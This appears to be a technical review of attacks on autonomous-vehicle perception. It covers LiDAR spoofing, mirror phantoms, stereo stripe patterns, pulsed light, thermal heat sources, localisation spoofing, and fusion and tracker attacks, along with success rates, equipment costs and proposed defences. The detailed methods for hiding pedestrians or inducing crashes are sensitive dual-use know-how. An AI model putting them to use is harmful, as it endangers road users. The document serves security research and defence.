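Before 2025, researchers had spoofed LiDARs mostly in laboratories or on vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues tested their attacks on a private road. A human drove the car, which had a LiDAR on its roof, at up to 60 km/h. A roadside spoofing device tracked the car from 110 metres away using the infrared light that the LiDAR must emit. The attack was meant to hide a pedestrian standing two metres from the lane.

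The team made four runs at each speed and tested two LiDARs, one with fingerprinting and one without. The results at 60 km/h were as follows.

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: detected without attack | No fingerprinting: attack success | Fingerprinting: detected without attack | Fingerprinting: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
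| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The paper's main result, an attack success rate of at least 96% down to 20 metres, applies to the LiDAR without fingerprinting. A car at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake, plus about 8 metres for every half-second of reaction time, so if its software first detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, it probably can't stop in time.

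Against the fingerprinted LiDAR, the attack succeeded 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres, but it may have made no difference there, because the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack. The evidence is stronger at 50 to 70 metres, where the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. The team attributes the attack's later failures to its equipment, which sometimes didn't fire because it missed the LiDAR's light.

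### The crash at 5 km/h

In a separate test, the team attacked a small development vehicle while Autoware, an open-source driving system, controlled its steering and braking. The vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into the mock car during the attack. The team limited the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. In an injection test at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

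Unlike the sign experiments, this shows that a false reading can pass through perception and planning and cause a collision. However, the vehicle relied on an older LiDAR with a predictable scan, and nobody has combined the study's two halves by attacking a car while it drives itself at 60 km/h. Sato and colleagues think the attack would very likely also cause a crash at higher speeds. That is plausible for a similar vehicle, but they acknowledge that a robotaxi has other sensors and perhaps its own countermeasures.

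The attack also requires more equipment and knowledge than a sticker attack. The attacker needs a clear line of sight from the roadside, a laser stronger than the LiDAR's reflections, and a mount that can keep the laser aimed at a small moving target. The custom hardware cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments that ran it cost several times as much. The tested device was designed for a straight, flat road and a LiDAR at a known height. The attacker must also know which LiDAR the car uses, but does not need to know which neural network interprets its output.

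### Mirrors and a LiDAR's own light

Fingerprinting should stop at least some foreign pulses, but Yahia and colleagues sent none. They placed mirrors near the road. A mirror angled away from the car can hide an object behind it, because the LiDAR's pulses never reach the object. A mirror can also direct the pulses onto something else and back again. The LiDAR assumes that light travels in a straight line, so it places the reflected object behind the mirror, at a distance of

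$$d_{\text{measured}} = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

When a mirror reflects an object towards a car's LiDAR, a phantom object appears in the direction of the mirror. Its distance from the LiDAR is the distance from the LiDAR to the mirror plus the distance from the mirror to the real object. If the mirror is 8 metres away and the object is 5 metres from the mirror, the phantom appears 13 metres away. Such phantoms triggered emergency braking in an experimental vehicle running Autoware.

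The returning pulses are the car's own and carry the right fingerprint. The LiDAR measures the length of the light's path correctly, and the error comes only from treating that path as a straight line out and back.

### Stripes that change the distance

A stereo camera estimates distance without sending out any light. It takes pictures from two positions and measures how far each object shifts between them. For a shift of $s$ pixels, the distance is

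$$Z = \frac{fB}{s}$$

where $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With $B = 0.12$ metres and $f = 1{,}000$, a shift of 12 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

The software finds the shift by matching each patch of one picture to the same patch in the other. Stripes make this ambiguous because one stripe looks like the next. If the stripes repeat every four pixels, shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels fit about equally well, so the object could be 15, 10 or 7.5 metres away.

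*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that controls the distance a camera measures. With one popular commercial stereo camera, the attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system, and in the CARLA simulator the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of the vehicle then appeared closer than it was.

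Repeating a pattern isn't always enough to fool the software. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simply repeated pattern was estimated to be 7.1 metres away when it was actually 7 metres away. The repetition creates several candidate matches, but something else must make the software choose a wrong one. Bhupathiraju and Ishizue's team traces the vulnerability to how the cameras sample pixels and how their software calibrates the images, which may explain why the team's patterns worked and the simply repeated one didn't.

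An attacker can also create a false match with light. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes two light sources, each of which looks brighter to a different camera. The software matches the two bright spots as if they were one object and calculates that an obstacle is nearby.

### Pulsed light and heat

Many cameras capture scenes with very bright and very dark areas by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) picture. Short exposures keep the detail in bright areas, and long ones keep it in the shadows. Merging relies on the light staying about the same throughout, but a flashing light can add much more light to one exposure than to another.

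Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, tested such flashes on eight cameras. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and about a third of those from a home security camera were at least 80% darker than the same scene under a steady light. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in places.

The attack left the security camera's picture only slightly darker than it was without any added light. Median brightness was 11.2 in the dark scene, 9.0 under the flashes and 68.2 under steady light, so comparing the flashes with steady light exaggerates the darkening. One camera without HDR lost at least half its brightness in more than a quarter of frames, so HDR merging can't be the only cause of the darkening.

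The team also tested a parked car with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, placing the light 3 metres in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23% of frames, while a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter and were partly lost in glare. The display normally showed a green path, or a red one when something blocked the way, but it showed neither during the attack. The researchers did not examine what the software had detected, so it may have missed the obstacle or detected a problem with the camera.

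Against a moving car, this attack looks weaker than LiDAR spoofing. In simulation, its effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 60 km/h covers in 0.6 seconds, and nearly disappeared in daylight.

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, which helps them find people at night or in fog. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, in *The Heat is On*, a paper for NDSS 2026, found three weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with an ordinary heat source. The most damaging concerns contrast. The camera has to compress thousands of heat levels into 256 shades, and in scenes with large temperature differences its processing becomes roughly linear. Leaving out a constant factor, a raw reading $I$ becomes

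$$I_{\text{out}} = 255 \times \frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}$$

where $I_{\min}$ and $I_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest readings in the picture. Suppose the readings run from 2,000 to 4,000 and a pedestrian has a reading of 3,000. The pedestrian gets shade 128, in the middle of the scale. If a hot object raises the maximum to 12,000, the pedestrian drops to shade 26 and almost merges with the background, even though their temperature has not changed.

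The camera's periodic calibration is also vulnerable. If the camera calibrates while a hot object is in view, the correction leaves a mark in the picture that remains after the object has gone, until the next calibration, which can be minutes later. The third weakness is that reflections in the lens create a ghost image with the shape of the heat source. A heat source shaped like a person can therefore produce a false pedestrian through either calibration or lens reflections.

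The contrast flaw cut average precision by about 50% for pedestrian detection and by 45% for models that combine thermal and ordinary images. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attacks hid pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and created false obstacles in 91% of attempts. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, compares this approach with heated or cooled patches on a person's clothing. Patches require less knowledge of the camera but more control over the scene.

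### Making a car lose its place

A self-driving car also uses LiDAR to work out where it is. Its software compares the latest point cloud with an earlier one or with a map, and looks for the movement that makes the two fit best. If $p_i$ is a point in the new cloud and $q_i$ is its nearest match in the old one, the software looks for the movement $T$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|T p_i - q_i\|^2.$$

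The accuracy of the fit depends on the surroundings. Two long, straight walls fix the car's sideways position, but they look the same a metre further on, so only a few features, such as a doorway or a lamp post, fix its position along the road. An attacker who removes those features can cause a large error while leaving most of the point cloud intact.

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) developed a score that identifies places where such important points lie close together, so that one spoofing device can affect most of them. Open areas tend to be more vulnerable than streets with buildings on all sides. In tests with a ground vehicle, removal attacks caused position errors of 4.2, 6.1 and 8.4 metres in three localisation programs. An error of 0.29 metres can be enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road. However, the programs relied on LiDAR alone, without motion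 sensors or satellite positioning.

A year later, the same group carried out an attack in places with plenty of features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) injects a false wall that moves. In a simplified example, a car is parked, 800 real points indicate that it hasn't moved, and 200 false points indicate that it has moved half a metre since the last scan. The best fit in the formula above is the average, 0.1 metres. At ten scans a second, the error reaches 3 metres in three seconds. Real programs discard matches that are too far apart, so the wall must move only a little between scans.

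In simulation, this attack caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a wall at a fixed distance. Two of the three programs also used motion sensors, which did not prevent the errors. The success rate was nearly 100% with real equipment indoors, but the team got this figure by running the programs 100 times on each recording. It shows that the programs fail reliably on those recordings, but it is weaker evidence of how often a new attack would work.

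The proposed defence, ISD-SLAM, uses the motion sensors as a separate check. A laser can't change what an accelerometer or a wheel sensor measures. The defence calculates

$$D = w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}}$$

where the two errors are the differences in direction and speed between the LiDAR's estimate and that of the motion sensors, and the weights $w$ determine how much each counts. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the car ignores the LiDAR's position and continues on its motion sensors alone. It restarts the LiDAR localisation after the attack. In simulation, 96% of alarms were correct and the check caught 97% of the errors.

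The car can't continue like this for long. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.05 m/s², the position error grows as $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.05 \times t^2$ and reaches 0.29 metres after 3.4 seconds. Wheel sensors slow this drift but don't stop it. An attacker could also try to keep the false movement just below the threshold. At 0.1 metres per second, the false movement would reach the lane line in about three seconds. The published tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the check. The weights are also hard to set for a route the developers don't know in advance.

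### Where a better network would not help

Adversarial training relies on the altered input still containing enough information to determine the correct answer. A stop sign with stickers still looks like a stop sign to a person, so a better network could in principle recognise it. Sensor spoofing may remove that information. If an empty road and a road with a hidden pedestrian both produce the same sensor reading $x$, any network outputs $f(x)$ in both cases and must be wrong in one of them, however well it is trained.

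Mirrors come close to producing a phantom with the same LiDAR points as a real object, and no network that receives only those points can tell such a phantom from the object. Stripes also create a real ambiguity for stereo cameras, although other parts of the picture may help to resolve it. Several of the systems that failed had no neural network in the affected part. The Autoware vehicle that hit the mock car grouped LiDAR points with a conventional clustering algorithm, and two of the stereo programs and the localisation programs in *SLAMSpoof* were also conventional.

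In heat attacks, the YOLOv8 detector lost precision more gradually than YOLOv5 as the heat source became hotter. The researchers suspect this is because YOLOv8's training included changes in brightness and contrast. Yet all three detectors they tested became nearly useless at finding pedestrians once the source was hot enough. Changing the camera's signal processing worked much better, reducing the loss of precision from 50% to 4%.

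Other teams also correct the data before it reaches the network. Domeke and colleagues discard an exposure that doesn't fit the others before the camera merges them. This reduced the median brightness error from 60% to 13% in simulation, but their prototype needs about 109 milliseconds for each picture, which is too slow for a car's camera. The stereo team's software recognises repeated patterns and suppresses the wrong match. The University of Florida quotes the team's leader, Sara Rampazzi, as saying that the aim is to fix the root cause instead of adding more data. This fix would also be useful without an attacker, because fences and other regular structures can cause the same error.

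A flood of laser pulses is harder to defend against. Sato and colleagues expect that software could easily detect its distinctive random pattern, but detection doesn't bring back the pedestrian's points. Better authentication can reject a false distance, but it can't recover the true one from under a stronger signal. The car then has to respond without being able to see in that direction. It may hit someone if it carries on, but if it always stops, anyone with a suitable laser can stop it, as the false wall did. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, but they call the right response an open problem that depends heavily on the situation. Other kinds of sensor might fill the gap if the attacker hasn't disturbed them too.

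## Does combining several sensors solve the problem?

A laser that hides a pedestrian from a car's LiDAR does not necessarily hide them from its camera. This is the argument for redundancy: an attacker has to fool every sensor that could have detected the danger. Suppose the camera misses an attacked obstacle 10% of the time, and so does the LiDAR. If the two failures are independent, the chance that both sensors miss it is

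$$P(C \cap L) = P(C)\,P(L) = 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01.$$

With one sensor the car misses one such obstacle in ten, and with two it misses one in a hundred.

Independence is plausible when the failures have different causes. Darkness blinds a camera but not a LiDAR, which brings its own light. An attacker, however, will look for a cause that affects both, such as a single object whose shape neither network recognises. The general formula is

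$$P(C \cap L) = P(C)\,P(L \mid C),$$

where $P(L \mid C)$ is the chance that the LiDAR misses an object that the camera has already missed. If this is 90% because the same odd shape defeats both networks, the car misses 9% of the obstacles, and the second sensor has barely helped.

### Early and late fusion

Late fusion runs a separate network for each sensor and then compares their lists of objects. In the matching rule that Khan and colleagues give, the software projects the LiDAR's 3D box $b_L$ onto the camera image and measures how far it overlaps with the camera's box $b_C$:

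$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one covers}} > \tau$$

Suppose two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, and one is shifted sideways by 20 pixels. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their overlap is 0.67. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5, the software treats them as one object.

A system that combines sensors also needs a rule for objects that only one sensor detects. The table below assumes that an attack fools any given sensor 10% of the time, independently of the others.

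| The car accepts an object if | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors detects it | 1% | 19% |
| both of two sensors detect it | 19% | 1% |
| at least two of three sensors detect it | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With two sensors, one corrupted sensor can always decide the outcome in one direction. If the car responds to an object that either sensor detects, false LiDAR points alone can make it brake. If both sensors must detect the object, a blinded camera can make the car miss a pedestrian whom the LiDAR detects clearly. A majority vote among three sensors avoids this, but only if the third can detect the same objects about as well as the other two.

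Early fusion joins the data before any network has decided what is there. Khan and colleagues write the joined data as

$$F_{\text{early}} = \big[\,\phi_{\text{img}}(I)\,;\ \phi_{\text{pc}}(T \cdot PC)\,\big].$$

Here $\phi_{\text{img}}$ and $\phi_{\text{pc}}$ extract features from the image $I$ and the point cloud $PC$, and the calibration matrix $T$ lines the points up with the image. The brackets mean that the software puts the two sets of features side by side and passes them to one network. (Some researchers reserve "early" for raw data and very simple features, and speak of mid-level fusion when each sensor has its own network first.)

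This design has no explicit rule for handling disagreements between sensors. Training determines how much weight each sensor gets, and the split may be very uneven. Suppose the final score is 0.9 times the camera's evidence plus 0.1 times the other sensor's, and both values are 0.8. If an attack cuts the camera's evidence to 0.1, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.17, even though the other sensor's evidence hasn't changed.

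### One shape for camera and LiDAR

Stickers change an object's colour but hardly affect the LiDAR's measurements. Shape affects both sensors. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used it to attack both at once in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. They started with a 3D computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. A program calculated how the object would appear in the camera image and which points the LiDAR would record, ran both networks on this data, and moved the corners of the model's surface to make both networks miss the object. It repeated this many times with the object at different positions and angles.

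Many LiDAR networks first sort the points into grid cells. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so moving it slightly usually changes nothing and gives the attacker no useful gradient. To get around this, the team replaced the hard cell boundary with a smooth approximation while computing the attack.

They then rendered the objects into 100 recorded street scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, which is the braking distance at 25 mph. Both networks missed the altered cone and an altered bench in every scene, and a child's toy car in 91% to 97% of them. The alterations moved the objects' corners by about 3.4 cm on average. Random bumps of similar size worked only 8% of the time. The team counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no late-fusion rule could have recovered the object.

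The physical evidence comes from separate tests. With a LiDAR on a real car, the network detected a printed 75 cm cube in only one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box, but this test had no camera. The test of both sensors together used a cone at less than one-sixth scale on a paper road, and both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions. The collisions happened in a simulator, where Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for the normal cone every time. All 100 runs used the same cone on the same single-lane road, so they are better evidence that the result is repeatable than that the attack works in a range of conditions.

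The attacker also knew the parameters of both networks. Objects made for one pair of networks fooled another pair about 75% of the time, but the four pairs came from only two LiDAR networks and two camera networks, so in many of these tests the two pairs had a network in common. The rate could be much lower against a completely unfamiliar system. The team tested only late fusion with fixed rules and left fusion by a neural network for future work.

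### False points behind a real car

Ordinary LiDAR spoofing rarely works against camera-LiDAR fusion, because the camera image shows no matching object. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that isolated false points produced a false car less than 5% of the time in three of four fusion detectors. The exception, EPNET, was unreliable even without an attack, when nearly 40% of its detections were false.

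The team then found a way to make the false points consistent with the camera image. A single camera records an object's direction but not its distance, so a box around a car in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, that extends away from the camera. If the attacker places the false points in this region, in front of the real car or behind it, they line up with the car in the image.

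The overlap formula gives an idea of how much room this leaves. An object's width and height in the image are inversely proportional to its distance. If the real car is at distance $d$ and a false car of the same size is centred behind it at distance $d'$, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \left(\frac{d}{d'}\right)^2,$$

which stays above 0.5 as long as $d'$ is less than about $1.41\,d$. A car 20 metres away could therefore appear to be up to 28 metres away without failing the match.

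Some designs use the camera's box to choose which LiDAR points to examine, instead of measuring overlap. In one example with such a detector, 20 false points placed 7 metres behind a real car were enough to move the detection to the false position, even though the real car had 238 points of its own.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on recorded scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset. Against each of the seven detectors, they managed to create a false object for nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away. They counted a car as vulnerable if at least one of the many combinations of point count and distance they tried succeeded, so the success rate of individual attacks could be lower. An attacker on the road would have to choose a good combination in advance, but would not need to know anything about the network.

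The false points can also move gradually from frame to frame. In one simulation at a junction, the tracker accepted eight of ten false positions over two seconds and predicted a collision with a stationary car. The team also altered recorded simulator data and ran it through Apollo, which braked hard for an object that wasn't there.

In the physical test, the spoofing device created stable points at chosen distances behind a real car, but both the device and the LiDAR were stationary. The LiDAR also fired in a regular pattern, whereas many newer models randomize their timing, which scatters injected points.

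### When the camera outweighs the radar

Radar measures distance directly, so it might help correct errors caused by an attack on the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on five published systems, two that detect objects and three that estimate the distance to each part of the image. The study simulates eight attacks on the camera images (seven kinds of blur and a lens distortion) and three on the radar data (wrong distances, false points and missing points), altering only one sensor's data at a time.

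The following table compares vertical motion blur with two of the radar attacks. It shows the change in mean average precision, a standard detection score, for the object detectors and the change in average error for the distance estimators.

| System | Weakest blur | Strongest blur | 70% of radar points missing | Radar distances off by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection score) | −20% | −25% | −3% | −4% |
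| CRN (detection score) | −14% | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RC-PDA, more accurate version (distance error) | +48% | +175% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave (distance error) | +251% | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN (distance error) | +104% | +333% | +2% | +17% |

The study's figure of a 251% rise in error from even the weakest blur applies only to Cam&mmWave, but the imbalance between the sensors appears in all five systems. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the amount of data each sensor supplies, since a camera image is dense while radar gives only scattered points. The detectors commonly use the image to propose objects and then keep only the radar points that fit those proposals, so they discard many false radar points before they can do harm.

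The same filtering limits how much the radar can help. If a detector's score falls by only 3% when it loses 70% of the radar points, the radar wasn't contributing much. That can make the system look robust against radar attacks, but it also means the radar can't be expected to take over when the camera fails.

The object detectors' losses may also be larger than they appear. Zhou and colleagues blurred only the front camera's images, but the cars in the nuScenes dataset they used have six cameras. If the score covers all directions, it may level off at a 25% loss because the detectors had little performance left to lose in the front view. None of the eight image attacks was optimised against a particular network, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage with less visible changes.

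### Pedestrians generated from text

In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker may not need a network's parameters to produce an object that several detectors miss. A language model edits a text description of a pedestrian, changing details such as clothing or a carried bag, and a generator turns the description into a 3D figure. The system inserts the figure into recorded camera and LiDAR data and keeps the edits that lower the detectors' confidence scores. A penalty on unusual shapes keeps the figure close to a normal pedestrian.

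The study used two detectors, one that takes only camera images and one that fuses camera and LiDAR data. Whether a figure escaped depended strongly on which of them the program had optimised it against:

| Figure optimised against | Camera detector missed it | Fusion detector missed it | Both missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither detector | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% |
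| the fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| both detectors | 68% | 96% | 64% |

The first row fits the argument for redundancy, since 5% of 20% is 1%. In the last row, 68% of 96% is 65%, so the two misses still look roughly independent during the attack. But a single object has raised both miss rates, so multiplying them no longer gives a small number, as it does in ordinary traffic.

These results come entirely from simulation and cover 50 moments from ten driving scenes, with each figure 5 to 15 metres ahead and turned to face four directions. The program made a new figure for each moment and could query the detectors 800 times, which nobody could do with a passing car. The figures still transferred fairly well without further changes. When Li and colleagues substituted another camera detector, both detectors missed 54% of the figures, and with another fusion detector, both missed 66%.

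The study's comparison with the 2021 attack is hard to trust. It reports that the older method escaped the camera detector in 18.6% of trials and both detectors in 20.9%. The two figures can't both be right for the same set of trials, because whenever both detectors miss an object, the camera detector has missed it.

### How few studies test fusion

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 attack studies. Only seven concern systems with several sensors, and six interfere with the fusion stage. One of the seven used physical objects to disturb camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time, so even adding a third type of sensor does not guarantee security.

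Sixteen of the 48 papers nevertheless propose fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack they describe. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of over 500 papers, also lists the fragility of multi-sensor fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

### When vehicles share what they detect

Vehicles can also combine their sensor data with data from other vehicles and roadside units, which is called collaborative perception. A car that can't see past a lorry might learn of a pedestrian from another car on the far side. As with fusion within one car, participants can share raw data, features or lists of detected objects.

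Sharing sensor data between vehicles also lets a dishonest participant report false objects. The usual defences compare the reports and treat any participant that disagrees with the majority as untrustworthy. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustFlip, an attack that makes these defences reject an honest car. It uses an object that looks different from different directions. In one version, a LiDAR behind the object detects almost nothing, because its pulses pass through a gap, while a LiDAR to the side detects something like a car. The car behind therefore reports an empty space and the others report a vehicle. All the reports are honest, but the defence treats the car behind as untrustworthy because it disagrees with the majority.

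The attack's effect depends heavily on the defence and the detector. MATE, a defence that keeps a running trust score for each vehicle, penalised the honest car in 87.76% of scenarios in the worst case, compared with 12.93% without the attack. With a different detector, MATE penalised the honest car in 43% of scenarios under attack, compared with 20% without it.

The harm to detection was smaller. Average precision fell by up to 6 percentage points, and only part of this seems to come from lost trust in the honest car. The 6-point drop occurred with the LUCIA defence, which flagged the honest car only slightly more often with the attack (33%) than without it (32%). Some of the loss probably came from cars failing to detect the strange object itself. Removing the honest car from every frame would have lowered average precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the system.

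A defence called ROBOSAC mostly resisted the attack because it compares whole scenes. Suppose two cars should each report the same 20 objects. If one car misses an object by mistake, the reports share 19 of 20 objects, or 95%. If an attacker's car adds a false object, they share 20 of 21, also about 95%. A defence that tolerates the first difference will also tolerate the second. A defence strict enough to detect the attacker's car may also flag the car that made a mistake.

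As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues propose TrustReflect. Each car applies the defence's test to its own data and marks doubtful areas. The other cars then ignore those areas when they judge its honesty. This cut the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100%. However, a dishonest car could mark areas as doubtful to withhold what it had detected there.

The main results come from two datasets, one simulated and one recorded on real roads with the object's LiDAR points added afterwards. The team also built full-size prototypes by hand and scanned them on a closed road, with everything stationary. The detector missed them from behind but detected them from the side. The attacker must know the detection network and the defence in advance to design the optimised shapes.

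### What fusion still costs an attacker

Fusion does work against attacks that don't account for it. Pedestrians that *Agent-OBJ* optimised against the camera alone escaped the camera detector 78% of the time but the fusion detector only 23% of the time, hardly more often than unaltered pedestrians. LiDAR spoofing on its own also mostly failed. To succeed more often, the attacker needs a shape that works on both sensors, or a real car in the right place and a clear line of sight to the victim. Cao and colleagues point out that two separate attacks, such as stickers for the camera and a laser for the LiDAR, would also need precise synchronisation.

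A car can make attacks even harder by running a complete single-sensor detector alongside the fused one. The figures optimised against the fusion detector escaped it 87% of the time, but escaped both detectors only 14% of the time. A car that brakes when either detector finds a pedestrian would have missed far fewer of them, but would also have more false alarms. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs at different positions on the car, because one shape would then have to work from several angles. They warn that an object's shape also affects radar.

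Designs that keep separate detectors should also lose less accuracy when one sensor fails, since blinding the camera does not change which objects the LiDAR detects. Joining the data late is not enough by itself. Zhou and colleagues class DORN as late fusion, but it joins features instead of finished detections, and its error more than quadrupled under the strongest vertical blur.

For systems that join features, Zhou and colleagues propose weights that change with each sensor's reliability:

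$$F = w_c F_c + w_r F_r, \qquad w_c + w_r = 1$$

$F_c$ and $F_r$ are the camera and radar features. In the earlier example, the attack cut the score to 0.17 because the camera had a weight of 0.9. If the system detected the problem and lowered that weight to 0.2, the score would recover to 0.66. If the damage were severe, the system could switch to a path that relies mainly on the other sensor. The team has not yet built or tested either mechanism.

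An attacker could target the weights by making a healthy sensor look unreliable, which would push the car towards relying on the corrupted one. TrustFlip similarly makes other vehicles distrust an honest car. When a camera and a radar disagree, the car can tell that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each sensor's readings with what the car expected from previous frames, but slowly moving false points passed a tracker's check of this kind in Hallyburton's simulations. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of how a car can identify the corrupted sensor in the fraction of a second before it must act.

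## When does a perception error become a crash?

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois suggested in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that self-driving cars might have little to fear from adversarial examples. A moving car photographs a stop sign from many distances and angles. They argued that an altered sign might fool the detector at one distance but not at most others, so a majority vote over recent frames would be enough to recognise the sign.

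Researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered with one iterative attack, compared with 65% of unaltered signs. At 1.5 metres, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack made almost no difference. The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one case the detector misidentified the sign as a sports ball, but only for two frames.

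The result at 1.5 metres is weaker than it looks, because the detector also missed 72% of the unaltered signs. One of the attacks computed against a classifier worked better from farther away. But the tests allowed much larger changes than were usual at the time, which should have helped the attacker.

The paper ended by asking whether anyone could make an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) answered the same month in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, using Expectation over Transformation, the averaging that RP2 also uses. They 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it from 100 different viewpoints. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in two. This showed that such objects exist, but classifying photographs of a turtle is very different from detecting a stop sign from a car.

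By December, three of the four Illinois researchers had fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised a pattern over frames from videos of cars approaching stop signs. It worked well when they pasted it into new videos. They also printed three versions, two of which fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third had a much more extreme pattern and did better, though poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped. Their objection had narrowed by then to the claim that a pattern has to be large and conspicuous to keep working once printed.

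Both sides counted frames or photographs. Testing whether a car would stop required connecting the detector to a tracker, a planner and brakes.

### What the tracker remembers

A tracker normally ignores an object until the detector has found it in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes it only after the detector has missed it for $R$ consecutive frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019; not the team behind FTE) cites a recommended setting of $H = 6$ and $R = 60$ for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. With these settings, the tracker waits 0.2 seconds before it accepts an object and keeps it for two seconds after the last detection.

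To erase an object from this tracker, an attacker has to fool the detector 60 times in a row. If each attempt works 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of 60 successes is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%.

Jia and colleagues found a much shorter attack, which they call tracker hijacking. The tracker estimates each object's velocity from its past positions and uses it to predict the object's position in the next frame. The attack removes the true box around a car and adds a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to accept it as the same car. If the false box is half a metre to the left, then at 30 frames a second it implies a sideways speed of 15 metres per second. Even if the tracker adopts only a tenth of this speed, the car's predicted position drifts 3 metres in two seconds, roughly the width of a lane.

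On 20 recorded video clips, the attack succeeded almost every time with three attacked frames, while attacks that only erased the detection box succeeded at most 25% of the time. If the attack makes a parked car seem to pull out, the error can remain in the tracker for two seconds, long enough to cause hard braking. But if it makes a real car seem to move out of the way, the tracker recovers the car after six normal detections, or 0.2 seconds. Because the clips were recordings, no car reacted to either error.

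### Half a second at 60 km/h

At 60 km/h a car travels 16.7 metres per second, so it covers 8.3 metres during a half-second perception error. Whether the error causes a crash depends on how much room the car has left.

With a deceleration $a$, a car at speed $v$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. That is 23 metres for hard braking at 6 m/s², and 41 metres for gentler braking at 3.4 m/s². If the car has to brake hard at 23 metres and starts $t$ seconds late, it reaches the obstacle at a speed of

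$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,v\,t}.$$

A delay of half a second gives 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. Even 0.2 seconds gives 23 km/h.

If the same half-second error happens earlier, just as the car would have begun a gentle stop at 41 metres, the car still has almost 33 metres left when the error ends. It can avoid a crash by braking at 4.3 m/s² instead of 3.4, which the passengers may notice.

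An attacker who wants to erase an object that the car is already tracking therefore has to finish before the car reaches its last braking point. With $f$ frames per second, the misses must begin at a distance of at least

$$d_{\text{start}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{vR}{f}.$$

For hard braking and 30 frames a second, this gives the following distances.

| Frames the tracker waits before deletion | Time | Distance travelled | Misses must begin at |
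|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (a setting from Baidu's Apollo) | 0.2 s | 3.3 m | 26 m |
| 40 (a setting from a research paper) | 1.3 s | 22 m | 45 m |
| 60 (the recommended two seconds) | 2.0 s | 33 m | 56 m |

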